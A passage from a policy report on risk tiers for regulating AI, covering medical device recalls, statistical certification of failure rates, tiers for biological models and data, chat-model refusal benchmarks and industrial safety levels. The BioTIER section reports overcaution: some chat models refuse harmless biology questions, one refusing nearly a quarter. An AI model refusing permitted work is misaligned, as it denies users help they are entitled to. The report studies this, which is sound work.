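| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | Those without reported clinical validation (2.8 times the odds) |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Those combining software with hardware (4.5 times the hazard) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | Those with reported adverse events (39% recalled, against 4% of the others) |

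The evidence on clinical validation is less solid than the first row suggests. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. But in the full model, the clearest remaining signal was for devices whose study information was missing. They had 1.4 times the hazard, with a plausible range from 0.84 to 3.5, which includes 1, or no effect. With only 43 recalled devices and more than 30 possible explanations, the estimate could hardly have been precise.

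The timing of the recalls is more worrying, because Lee and colleagues found that 43% came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. This suggests that checks before sale miss faults that soon show up in hospitals. In *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) attribute 42% of 162 AI device recalls to software design, compared with 7% of recalls among other 510(k) devices.

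How people use a device also affects its risk. Ren and colleagues counted 31 devices with reported use problems, such as staff not operating the software as the manufacturer expected, and manufacturers had recalled 12 of them. A device's FDA class doesn't reflect how well the staff in a particular hospital understand the product, so it can't be used to predict these problems.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events, of which 458 were malfunctions, 30 were injuries and one was a death, so most hurt nobody. Other harms may never be recorded. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the doctor who finds it a year later might not suspect the software. Ren and colleagues name risk class as a factor for future research. Until more AI devices reach the other classes, nobody can say with much confidence whether the US classes correspond to the harm that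 medical AI does.

### How much proof a numerical limit demands

A regulator could set a maximum failure rate instead of using broad classes. For example, it could require that a triage tool misrank no more than one urgent patient in 10,000. The manufacturer would have to prove that the tool meets this limit, and the amount of testing needed is easy to calculate.

Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The manufacturer can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than p if a tool with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

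e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

Zero failures in n trials therefore bound the failure rate at about 3/n. The required number of trials rises quickly as the limit gets stricter:

| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

Published tests of medical AI are nearer the top of this table. Lin and colleagues found a median sample size of 300 among the FDA summaries that reported one. A device that made no mistakes in a test of that size could still fail one patient in a hundred.

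The trials also have to involve the kind of patient the limit covers. If the limit is one error per 10,000 patients with heart attacks, visits by people with sprained ankles don't count. If one visit in a hundred involves a heart attack, the hospital group sees 5,000 such patients a year and needs six years to collect 30,000. The supplier will have changed the model long before then. A tester also can't reach 30,000 by rewording a thousand cases thirty times each, because a tool that gets a case wrong in one wording will often get it wrong in the others.

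A good tool can also fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000, ten times better than the limit, it still has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 trials. The regulator could allow one failure, but would then need about 47,000 trials for the same confidence. Trials on this scale are manageable for a camera that a computer can test overnight, but much harder if a doctor has to establish the right answer in every case.

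### A proposal for statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to make numerical limits the basis of AI regulation. They point out that the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be safe enough without saying what failure rate is acceptable. Their proposal has two stages:

1. A public authority sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions that it applies to, such as glare, scratches on a lens or sensor noise. This is a political decision, and it has to be public.
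2. The developer tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate under those conditions. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the limit.

The second stage uses a method called RoMA. It makes many slightly altered copies of a picture of a pedestrian, runs them through the model and records the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and rescales them if they don't. It uses the curve to calculate how often the model would choose that wrong answer. An extension called gRoMA averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin of error. Neither method needs access to the model's internals, so an outside inspector could repeat the test.

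The method is attractive because testers can use the curve to estimate the likelihood of rare failures they have never seen. If the wrong-answer scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model fails when a score reaches 0.5, a failure is six standard deviations above the average. On a normal curve, that happens about once in a billion times. But a few thousand samples can show only that the middle of the distribution looks normal, and they provide very little evidence about the extreme scores, which are the ones that hurt people.

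Levy and Perl illustrate the proposal with an automatic braking system and borrow aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour. gRoMA's margin of error comes from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures for this limit at 99% confidence. A computer that tested a million pictures a second would need about 73,000 years. The limit is also per hour, while the test measures failures per picture. A limit of one in a thousand pictures would require about 2.3 million pictures, which is feasible but far less strict than aviation's limit.

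On small networks of 300 artificial neurons, RoMA's estimates differed by less than 1% from exact calculations and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. An error of that size is small enough for checking a limit of one in ten, but far too large for one in a billion. Levy and Perl present the braking example as a proof of concept and acknowledge that full validation needs a real system in use.

The method's formal guarantee is also less dependable for language models. When researchers changed single characters to imitate typing errors, the scores often failed the test for a normal distribution, and the guarantee no longer held. The estimate was still close in one comparison (94.44%, against a true value of 94.61%), but a regulator could not certify a system on that basis. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks and misuse, so it would be little use for the protein laboratory, though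 it might suit the warehouse robot's camera.

The first stage is valuable even without the second. Society has never agreed on how many urgent patients a triage tool may misrank, and Levy and Perl list acute triage among the fields with no accident record from which to derive a figure. Requiring a public body to set one would expose a decision that manufacturers now make privately when they tune their products. Safety standards for industrial machinery and vehicles already require designers to consider a similar question.

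### Grading advanced AI: the Oxford convening

The most capable general-purpose models are especially hard to grade because they could cause catastrophic harm, the probability of that harm is unknown, and their behaviour varies with use. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to define risk tiers for these models. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) reports their conclusions.

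The memo argues that tiers should reflect expected harm, in the form "an X% chance of Y harm", instead of capability alone. A capability test can show that a model explains how to attack a power station, but not how many people want to attack one, whether they could get past the model's safeguards, or how well the station is defended. Governments know more about some of these factors than AI companies do, so the memo suggests that public bodies supply the information on threats.

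Since nobody can put numbers on every risk, the memo sets out an order of preference:

1. Use numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where the evidence supports them.
2. Where it doesn't, describe a set of representative scenarios. The full scenario marks the highest tier, and partial versions of it mark the lower ones.
3. Where even scenarios are impossible, fall back on capabilities.

Cybersecurity is the memo's main candidate for numerical grading, because organisations already report attacks and because AI should break into weak systems first, causing minor harms before major ones. The British tests described earlier partly support the second reason, since one model beat the weakly defended network first and others beat the hardened one later in the same year. But if only a few months separate minor from major harms, a regulator has little time to collect statistics.

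According to the memo, numbers will probably never work well for grading damage to fundamental rights or to public information. Scenarios would suit these harms better. A top tier might describe an election in which most voters can't tell real recordings of the candidates from fake ones, and a lower tier might describe the same problem in one town. Two assessors could still disagree about which scenario a model resembles, so this method has some of the ambiguity that Cox found in risk matrices. The memo uses a matrix as an illustration, although it recommends that each category correspond to measured quantities.

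Caputo and colleagues also recommend safety buffers, so that measurement errors don't put a dangerous system in too low a tier. If a tier begins at a one-in-10,000 chance of some harm and estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten, the regulator could place systems in that tier at an estimated chance of one in 100,000. The buffers should be larger where measurement is poor and in the higher tiers, where a mistake does more harm. Buffers are a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but one large enough to cover errors of a factor of ten thousand, as in the protein example, would put nearly every model in the top tier.

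The participants thought that benefits should eventually count too, since a model that speeds up medical research might justify some extra risk. They would leave benefits out of the tiers for now, because forecasting how much one model will help cure a disease is even harder than forecasting harm. They also concluded that governments and the public, not AI companies, should decide how much risk is acceptable.

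### China's grading method

China's earlier rules for AI services, as Levy and Perl describe them, grade risk mainly by how much a service can shape political discussion. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published as guidance in September 2025, sorts risk into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use the AI, how advanced it is and how widely people use it.

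The first factor resembles the use-based lists in European law, and the second resembles the AI companies' capability levels. The third, the number of users, is missing from both IMDRF's table and the FDA's model risk, so both would give a triage tool the same grade in one clinic as in a thousand. Counting users brings the grade closer to expected harm, since the same error rate does more damage when more patients depend on the tool. It helps less with the protein laboratory, where a single user could be enough to cause the harm.

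## Setting tiers for biological models and data

Biological models, which are AI models trained on data such as genomes or proteins, need their own tiers because the gravest harm they could cause would come from deliberate misuse. As the protein design example showed, a better model can be more dangerous, so a regulator can't put a model in a low tier just because it rarely makes mistakes.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, point out that toxins and non-contagious germs can hurt large groups of people but the damage is self-limiting, while a contagious germ can keep spreading. They want developers to test first for capabilities that could help someone cause a pandemic or a similar outbreak in animals or plants. Everyday biosafety concentrates instead on accidents that are common but less serious.

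Pannu and colleagues also want tests to cover capabilities, such as predicting what makes a germ more contagious, rather than knowledge about a list of named germs. A list is easy to follow, but it could miss a new threat that combines traits from several organisms.

According to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, testing a biological model by designing a new virus with it and measuring how harmful the virus is would probably be too dangerous and too expensive. GovAI suggests that governments instead start by regularly reviewing the published evidence on what existing tools can do.

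Chat models are somewhat easier to study, because testers can ask about things that scientists already know. *BioTIER* describes a randomised trial in which novices attempted laboratory procedures relevant to virology, some with help from mid-2025 chat models. The AI gave no statistically significant advantage overall, though it may have helped with individual steps. But so many people in both groups failed to finish that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and today's models are much more capable.

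Regulators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. The main proposals are based on a model's capabilities, its training data, the computing power used to train it, or the questions it refuses to answer.

### Four risk levels for models

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose four risk levels for biological models. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, published the framework. It relies on managed access, which means letting only checked users reach a model, with stricter checks for riskier models:

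| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: Low | Covers a broad range of genomes or proteins, but nobody has validated it in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: Medium | Redesigns one virus used in gene therapy so that patients' existing immunity doesn't block it | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
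| 4: High | Learned from the genomes of high-risk germs, with new laboratory data on how variants behave | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

The full model consists of its code, training data and weights (the numbers it learned in training). A user who has all of these can remove the safeguards, train the model further and pass it on, and the developer can't get it back. With a hosted interface, the user sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for unusual requests, refuse some of them and cut the user off. For this reason, the checks required above level 1 are one step lighter for a hosted interface than for release of the full model.

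Carter and Butchello suggest how to carry out the checks:

- For an identifiable, legitimate user, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group.
- For a user who needs a reason, it also verifies the person's identity, perhaps with a video call or official identity document, and looks for signs that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications.
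- For a user who needs a specific project, it checks the plans as well. It might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the work.

To choose a level, the developer first considers whether anyone could use the model in one of several broad misuse scenarios, such as making a germ more harmful. Three further factors can raise the level:

- The developer used new experimental data that isn't publicly available.
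- The model can produce working designs unlike anything found in nature.
- The model works across a wide range of organisms.

Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment by experts on how weapons programmes work and on who might attempt one. Most developers can't get that expertise, so the scenarios and factors are a substitute.

The framework might change very little for the laboratory in use (d). A specialised model that only scores how well an enzyme withstands heat probably belongs in level 1, so the laboratory can download it without any checks. If the laboratory later starts vaccine research and wants a level 4 model, it must document its project to get the full model, but it can use the hosted interface after explaining why it needs access.

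The level 2 example is harder to justify. Generality is supposed to raise a model's level, yet the broadest model in the table ranks below one that works on a single gene-therapy virus, probably because nobody has shown in a laboratory that the broad model's designs work. That ranking is fair given the evidence so far, but the model could be more capable than tests have shown.

Suppose a developer gives the full model to a thousand legitimate users at level 2, and a year later a laboratory shows that its designs work very well. The model now belongs in a higher level, but a thousand users already have copies. The rule also gives developers a reason to avoid laboratory tests, the same incentive Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised in capability-based tiers. It would be safer to offer broad models only through a hosted interface until somebody has tested them.

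### How many models are risky?

Most biological models probably pose little danger. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, largely excludes tools for tasks such as harmless classification and quality control.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to identify the exceptions in their Global Risk Index of 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, explains how they scored them. The researchers defined eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and found 1,131 tools. They shortlisted 57 advanced ones and examined what each could contribute to misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it. They then combined these judgements into one score:

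| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action after a case-by-case assessment |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action required |

The researchers picked the 57 tools from the most advanced, so the 23% rated red is not an estimate for biological tools in general. The 13 red tools are about 1% of all those found, although nobody scored the other 1,074. More than 60% of the red tools, or at least eight, were open source, so managed access would come too late for the versions already released.

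Counting availability in a tool's score makes sense if the aim is to decide which tools need attention first. It would work less well if the tier determines access, because a developer could restrict access to lower its model's score, then use the lower score to argue for lifting the restriction. The NTI framework avoids this problem by setting the risk level first and the form of access afterwards.

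The index doesn't name the tools it assessed. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping people who want to misuse the tools. Withholding the names also means outsiders can't check the ratings.

A fixed list soon goes out of date. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor, still in development, that would keep assessing new tools. A language model would help screen technical descriptions before experts reviewed them. RAND would publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers could use to estimate the risk of their own models, but stresses that a good result would not certify a model as safe.

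### Five levels for data

A regulator can act earlier by controlling the data that makes a model dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name resembles the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond, so level 3 data doesn't have to come from a level 3 laboratory.

| Data level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed controls |
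|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions; optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, activity logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection | Verified identity, physical security keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
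| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans contagious, harmful or hard to treat | Approval for each use, inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes variants of possible pandemic viruses worse than the known natural ones | Screening in advance, plus the secure environment with extra checks such as facial recognition |

Level 1 is mostly genetic sequences and protein structures. The higher levels add functional data, which records what a virus or one of its parts does in an experiment. Bloomfield and colleagues treat functional data as riskier because cells and bodies are so complicated that people may learn little about how a virus behaves from its sequence alone.

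In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and can't take the data away. Staff check the results before releasing them. If researchers train a model on the most hazardous data, the environment should also stop them from exporting the model's weights. English researchers already study health records in a similar way through the OpenSAFELY service. Large AI training runs need far more computing power, and nobody has shown that the arrangement works at that scale.

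#### Does leaving data out make a model safer?

Two developers have tried excluding hazardous data when training their models. One of them made ESM3, a model that generates proteins. *Protein Set Transformer* reports that this developer removed viral sequences from the training data of ESM3's open version, along with sequences from organisms and toxins on a US control list. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, leaving out viral proteins noticeably reduced ESM3's scores on virus-related tests.

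Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from across the living world, but its developers left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans. The model then did poorly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) cites this result as evidence that the choice of training data shapes what a model can do.

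Users can add back data that developers left out of training. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model got better at predicting unseen sequences from such viruses and at one task related to immune evasion. This supports the idea that data matters, but it also shows that leaving data out gives limited protection if people can download both the model and the missing data.

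These experiments measured predictions and don't show that any version of either model could design a dangerous virus. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels a set of hypotheses for further testing. They assume that data mainly teaches a model about things closely related to what the data covers, and that functional data matters most. They acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from sequences alone. If future models can learn enough from sequences, level 1 would be too low for some of the data in it, and the whole scale would need revision.

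The levels also don't yet specify how much data is enough to matter. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses and judges its risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of those viruses infect humans. A regulator might accept that argument, but would need a rule about quantities to treat the next developer the same way.

Bloomfield and colleagues would leave such details to a new US body, the Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal the committee's decision to an independent body. The rules would cover companies as well as publicly funded laboratories, whereas US biosafety policy has often applied only to institutions that take government grants.

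The controls would apply only to new data, presumably because nobody can withdraw data that is already public. They could keep data from future experiments on dangerous variants out of training sets, but they would probably not have prevented the retraining of Evo 2, which used existing virus sequences.

### A compute threshold for biology

The United States briefly used training compute to set a tier for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the Commerce Department any model they trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10²³ operations. The order did not give the government power to block these models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By then, according to Pannu and colleagues, developers had built genome models above the threshold.

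Evo 2 is one of the largest. Its bigger version has 40 billion parameters, and *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) puts its training data at about 9 trillion DNA base pairs. Each token is a single letter of DNA, so the formula from earlier gives a rough estimate, using the more exact figure of 9.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

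| Threshold | FLOP | Evo 2 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Former US threshold for biological models | 10²³ | About 22 times the threshold |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | About 22% |
| California, New York and the proposed FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | About 2% |

The estimate is rough because the formula was derived from language models. But the true figure would have to be more than four times the estimate for Evo 2 to reach the EU's threshold, and 22 times smaller than the estimate for the model to fall below the former American threshold.

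The lower threshold suited biology better, but it was still based on computation, which is an unreliable guide to a model's risk. Training Evo 2 with human viruses in its data would have taken about the same amount of computation as training it without them. A small specialised model could be more worrying than either. Training a model with 100 million parameters on 100 billion letters of DNA from high-risk pathogens would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lower threshold. If the training data also included laboratory results on how variants of those pathogens behave, the model could belong in NTI's highest level. Zakaria notes that developers can build many biological tools with modest computing power and open data.

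#### Is Evo 2 a general-purpose model under EU law?

The model probably does not qualify under the European Commission's guidelines. It easily passes their compute test, which is also 10²³ FLOP, but fails their output test because it produces only DNA sequences.

One could argue for including Evo 2 under the exception for versatile models, since it makes predictions and designs for organisms of every kind and other developers can build on it. But all of its tasks concern biological sequences, so the case for leaving it out seems stronger.

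Including the model might not change much. The AI Act's research exemption could still apply, and because the model is at about 22% of the threshold for systemic risk, the stricter duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

### Tiers for questions to chat models

A chat model also knows a great deal of biology, most of it harmless. Its developer can grade the questions people ask instead of restricting the whole model. *BioTIER* tests how well this works. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions and sorted them into three classes:

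| Class | Questions | Content | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A very narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe | Refuse almost everyone, and remove the material from training data |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

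The researchers asked each of 52 models every question ten times, as ordinary users with no special access. A model did well if it refused the 398 questions in the first two classes and answered the 144 in the third.

Refusal rates for the risky questions ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless questions, more than any other model. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless questions. The wrongly refused questions were mostly close to the boundary between harmless and risky, such as general virology questions, so the strictest models were not refusing all biology questions.

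A model can refuse more risky questions without refusing many more harmless ones. When the researchers retested Gemini 3.1 Pro some weeks later, it refused 73.5% of the risky questions, up from 45.5%, and still answered nearly as many harmless ones. Two other models became more permissive over the same period, with GPT-5.5's refusal rate on risky questions falling from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%. Only Claude Opus 4.8 stayed about the same. If a regulator based a tier on refusal rates, a model could drop out of that tier within weeks while keeping the same name, so the regulator would have to keep testing.

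One strict developer also can't protect the public, because someone whose request is refused can try another model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 379 of the 398 risky questions, and combining the answers of six models raised this only to 388. Downloadable models were generally more permissive, and the strictest of them refused less than half of the risky questions.

These figures measure how often a model gives a substantive answer, but not whether the answer is correct or useful. A weak model that answers everything might help a malicious user less than a strong model that answers one question in twenty. The test also leaves out attempts to trick a model into answering, so a high refusal rate could overstate how well the model resists misuse.

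The middle tier depends on developers verifying that users are real scientists. This is difficult because users can share or fake credentials, and a verified scientist can still have bad intentions. *BioTIER* reports that no one has yet introduced such verification systematically for AI in biology.

### Open science and unequal access

Scientists need full access to models and data to reproduce results, find errors and build better models. Restrictions could slow vaccine research as well as misuse.

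The proposals address this partly by being narrow. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority of data open and lift the restrictions on any germ causing a major outbreak. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and reproduction of results as legitimate reasons for access. Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that controlling the most dangerous data would make it safer to release models openly, because users could not easily add what the developer had left out. This argument is good for new functional data but weaker for virus sequences that are already public.

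The second objection is that checks favour people at rich, well-known institutions. An email address from a famous university is easy to verify, while a capable researcher at a new institute in a poorer country may look suspicious to someone who has never heard of the institute. Several people interviewed for the NTI framework raised this problem and wanted flexible criteria. One wanted a person, not only software, to judge applications.

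Carter and Butchello reply that a hosted interface can widen access, because a laboratory that lacks the computers or staff to run a downloaded model could still use one through a browser. This is true for routine use, especially if access is cheap. An interface is less helpful to a laboratory that wants to examine the model itself or keep confidential work on its own computers.

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, would give institutions a larger role. Their scheme resembles the checks that banks make on customers:

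1. A researcher applies through a university, company or other institution, which vouches for them and shares responsibility for misuse.
2. The organisation hosting the model screens its outputs for signs of danger.
3. It also watches for behaviour that doesn't fit the researcher's stated purpose.

One reason to check users is that software can't yet reliably tell whether a new biological design is dangerous. Knowing a researcher's purpose helps reviewers judge doubtful cases. If someone developing an influenza vaccine generates sequences resembling viral proteins, a reviewer would probably let the work continue. The same output would need a closer look if the user had claimed to be studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

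Feldman and colleagues argue that applying for access would add little work, since laboratory scientists already need approval for experiments and would usually apply only once. A start-up could find an established partner or pay an outside organisation to vouch for it, and an independent researcher could find a sponsor. They see little reason for people outside any institution to have unsupervised access to tools that can design pandemic agents.

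That is convincing for the most dangerous tools, but less so for ordinary ones, and Feldman and colleagues accept looser requirements for lower-risk models. Their treatment of sponsorship is more troubling, because they count an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a sign of possible risk. A university might refuse simply because it doesn't know the applicant or doesn't want the paperwork, and the people the second objection is about are the most likely to be refused for these reasons.

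Companies have already started choosing who can use their biological models. OpenAI, for example, gives selected developers and government partners access to its life-science models through a programme called Rosalind Biodefense. Trump and colleagues warn that such programmes could favour organisations with the right cloud contracts and government connections. They propose choosing participants by role and competence, including scientists in regions likely to suffer an outbreak, and having independent auditors check the results.

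### What is law, and what happens when someone orders DNA

Few of these schemes have legal force:

| Scheme | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| NTI's four risk levels | Proposal that developers can adopt voluntarily |
| Global Risk Index | Research, with no legal effect |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Proposal for US law |
| US reporting threshold of 10²³ operations | In an executive order from October 2023; revoked in January 2025 |
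| EU rules for general-purpose models | Law, but probably don't cover models that produce only biological sequences |
| *BioTIER* classes | Voluntary test with recommendations |
| Screening of DNA orders | Mostly guidance and voluntary standards, depending on the country |

Manlangit and colleagues searched 18 American and British laws, policies and guidance documents for any enforceable duty that applies when an AI model produces a protein design. They found none that took effect before someone made something physical. Their paper came out of a hackathon in April 2026 and had no independent legal review, so the finding is not definitive, but nothing in the table contradicts it.

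In practice, the main checkpoint comes later, when someone turns a design into DNA. Suppose the laboratory in use (d) designs a new enzyme and orders the gene for it from a commercial supplier. The supplier may compare the sequence with databases of known germs and toxins, and check the customer's identity and whether the order fits their work. If the sequence resembles something dangerous, the supplier can ask for more evidence or refuse the order.

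How carefully a supplier checks an order for synthetic DNA can depend more on the supplier and the country than on what is ordered. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, found no binding global standard as of July 2026. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily follow detailed screening rules, but other companies don't have to. The European Union has no fully harmonised screening requirement. The United States relies on guidance and conditions for federally funded purchases, and a 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the main screening framework. Some laboratories can also avoid commercial suppliers by making DNA on a benchtop machine.

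AI makes screening harder because a protein designed with AI may not closely resemble anything in the databases. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere showed that existing screening software could miss some redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and that updated software missed far fewer. Some of the study's data and tools could help people evade the checks, so Microsoft and a biosecurity organisation called IBBIS released them through tiered access. This scheme covers only one set of research materials, but it already exists, unlike the five data levels.

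Kato and colleagues recommend a common minimum standard for all suppliers, covering checks on the sequence and the customer, record-keeping, and the handling of suspicious orders. They would combine it with training and shared screening services for poorer countries, whose suppliers might otherwise be unable to afford compliance.

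## Setting tiers for robots, vehicles and other physical systems

Robots, vehicles and industrial machines mostly hurt people by accident. The victims are usually close to the machine, and people notice the harm at once. A regulator can therefore count failures and set tiers by their frequency and severity, which nobody can do for epidemics started with a protein design tool.

A failure rate that sounds low can still be far too high. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. If it makes 10,000 movements a day, 100 of them are mistakes. In a warehouse, most of these might only leave a pallet a few centimetres out of place. A regulator needs to know how many could injure someone. Engineers had methods for grading that kind of failure long before robots ran on large AI models.

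### Safety integrity levels

The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety equipment in industry. It grades safety functions instead of whole machines. A safety function is one specific thing that equipment does to protect people, such as stopping a robot's wheels when someone comes too close. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of permitted failure rates:

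| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

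The middle column applies to a valve that shuts off gas in a rare emergency. The right-hand column applies to the warehouse robot in use (c), because people cross its path all day.

The robot's manufacturer can find the level it needs by starting from the injury and working backwards. The figures here are invented:

1. The hazard is that the loaded robot runs into a worker.
2. The tolerable rate is one serious injury in 10 million hours of operation, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
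3. If the stop function has failed, the next person in the robot's path has to get out of the way. One person in five doesn't manage it.
4. The stop function may therefore fail dangerously at most 10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or once in two million hours. This is in the SIL 2 band.

A warehouse with 100 such robots, each running 5,000 hours a year, could average one dangerous failure every four years and one serious injury every twenty. Whether that is acceptable is again a political judgement, made in step 2. The result is realistic, because ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, also calls for reliability equivalent to SIL 2 in the equipment that detects people.

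The manufacturer can lower the required level by changing the robot. If it moves so slowly that only one person in fifty fails to get clear, the permitted rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and SIL 1 is enough. The slower robot can then use a cheaper stop function without increasing the risk to workers.

A failure rate makes sense for parts that wear out, such as a relay that sticks, but software fails when circumstances trigger a mistake that was there from the start. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes how engineers should specify, write, review and test software, with more demanding methods at higher levels. A SIL certificate is based partly on calculations about hardware and partly on a record that engineers followed these methods.

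### Vehicle safety levels

Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262. An engineer imagines a particular fault in a particular driving situation and grades three things:

- **Severity** runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are likely to kill.
- **Exposure** is how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter. It runs from E1, very rarely, to E4, more than 10% of driving time. E3 covers 1% to 10%, and E2 is below 1%.
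- **Controllability** is whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. At C1, at least 99% of drivers could. At C2, at least 90% could, and at C3, fewer than that.

The standard lists the result for every combination, but adding the three numbers gives the same answers:

| Sum | Automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) |
|---|---|
| 10 | D, the strictest |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | None; ordinary quality control is enough |

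A fault that jerks the steering wheel at motorway speed scores S3, E4 and C3, so the steering needs ASIL D. A parking aid that brakes slightly late at walking pace might score S1, E3 and C2, and need no ASIL.

Adding up scores has a better basis than the risk matrices that Cox criticised. Each step in exposure or controllability represents roughly a tenfold change in probability, so adding the steps works like multiplying the probabilities. The method is weaker for severity, whose steps don't correspond to any fixed ratio of harm.

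The scheme was designed for cars with drivers. A fault that can kill (S3), matters in most driving (E4) and is easy for a driver to correct by braking (C1) is rated ASIL B. In a car without a driver, nobody can brake, so controllability becomes C3 and the same fault needs ASIL D, the top level. Many parts of a driverless car move up to that level for this reason.

### Why large learned models fit these levels badly

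Suppose the robot that is right 99% of the time works 20 hours a day. It then makes five mistakes an hour. If nothing else protected the staff, it would meet even the least strict end of SIL 2 only if no more than one in five million of its mistakes were dangerous.

A better model might fail rarely enough, but its manufacturer would struggle to prove it. By the rule of three used for medical devices, showing a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour takes six million hours of operation without one. The warehouse's 100 robots would need 12 years to accumulate those hours. Each retraining could change the model's behaviour in any situation, so the hours recorded before it would no longer be strong evidence.

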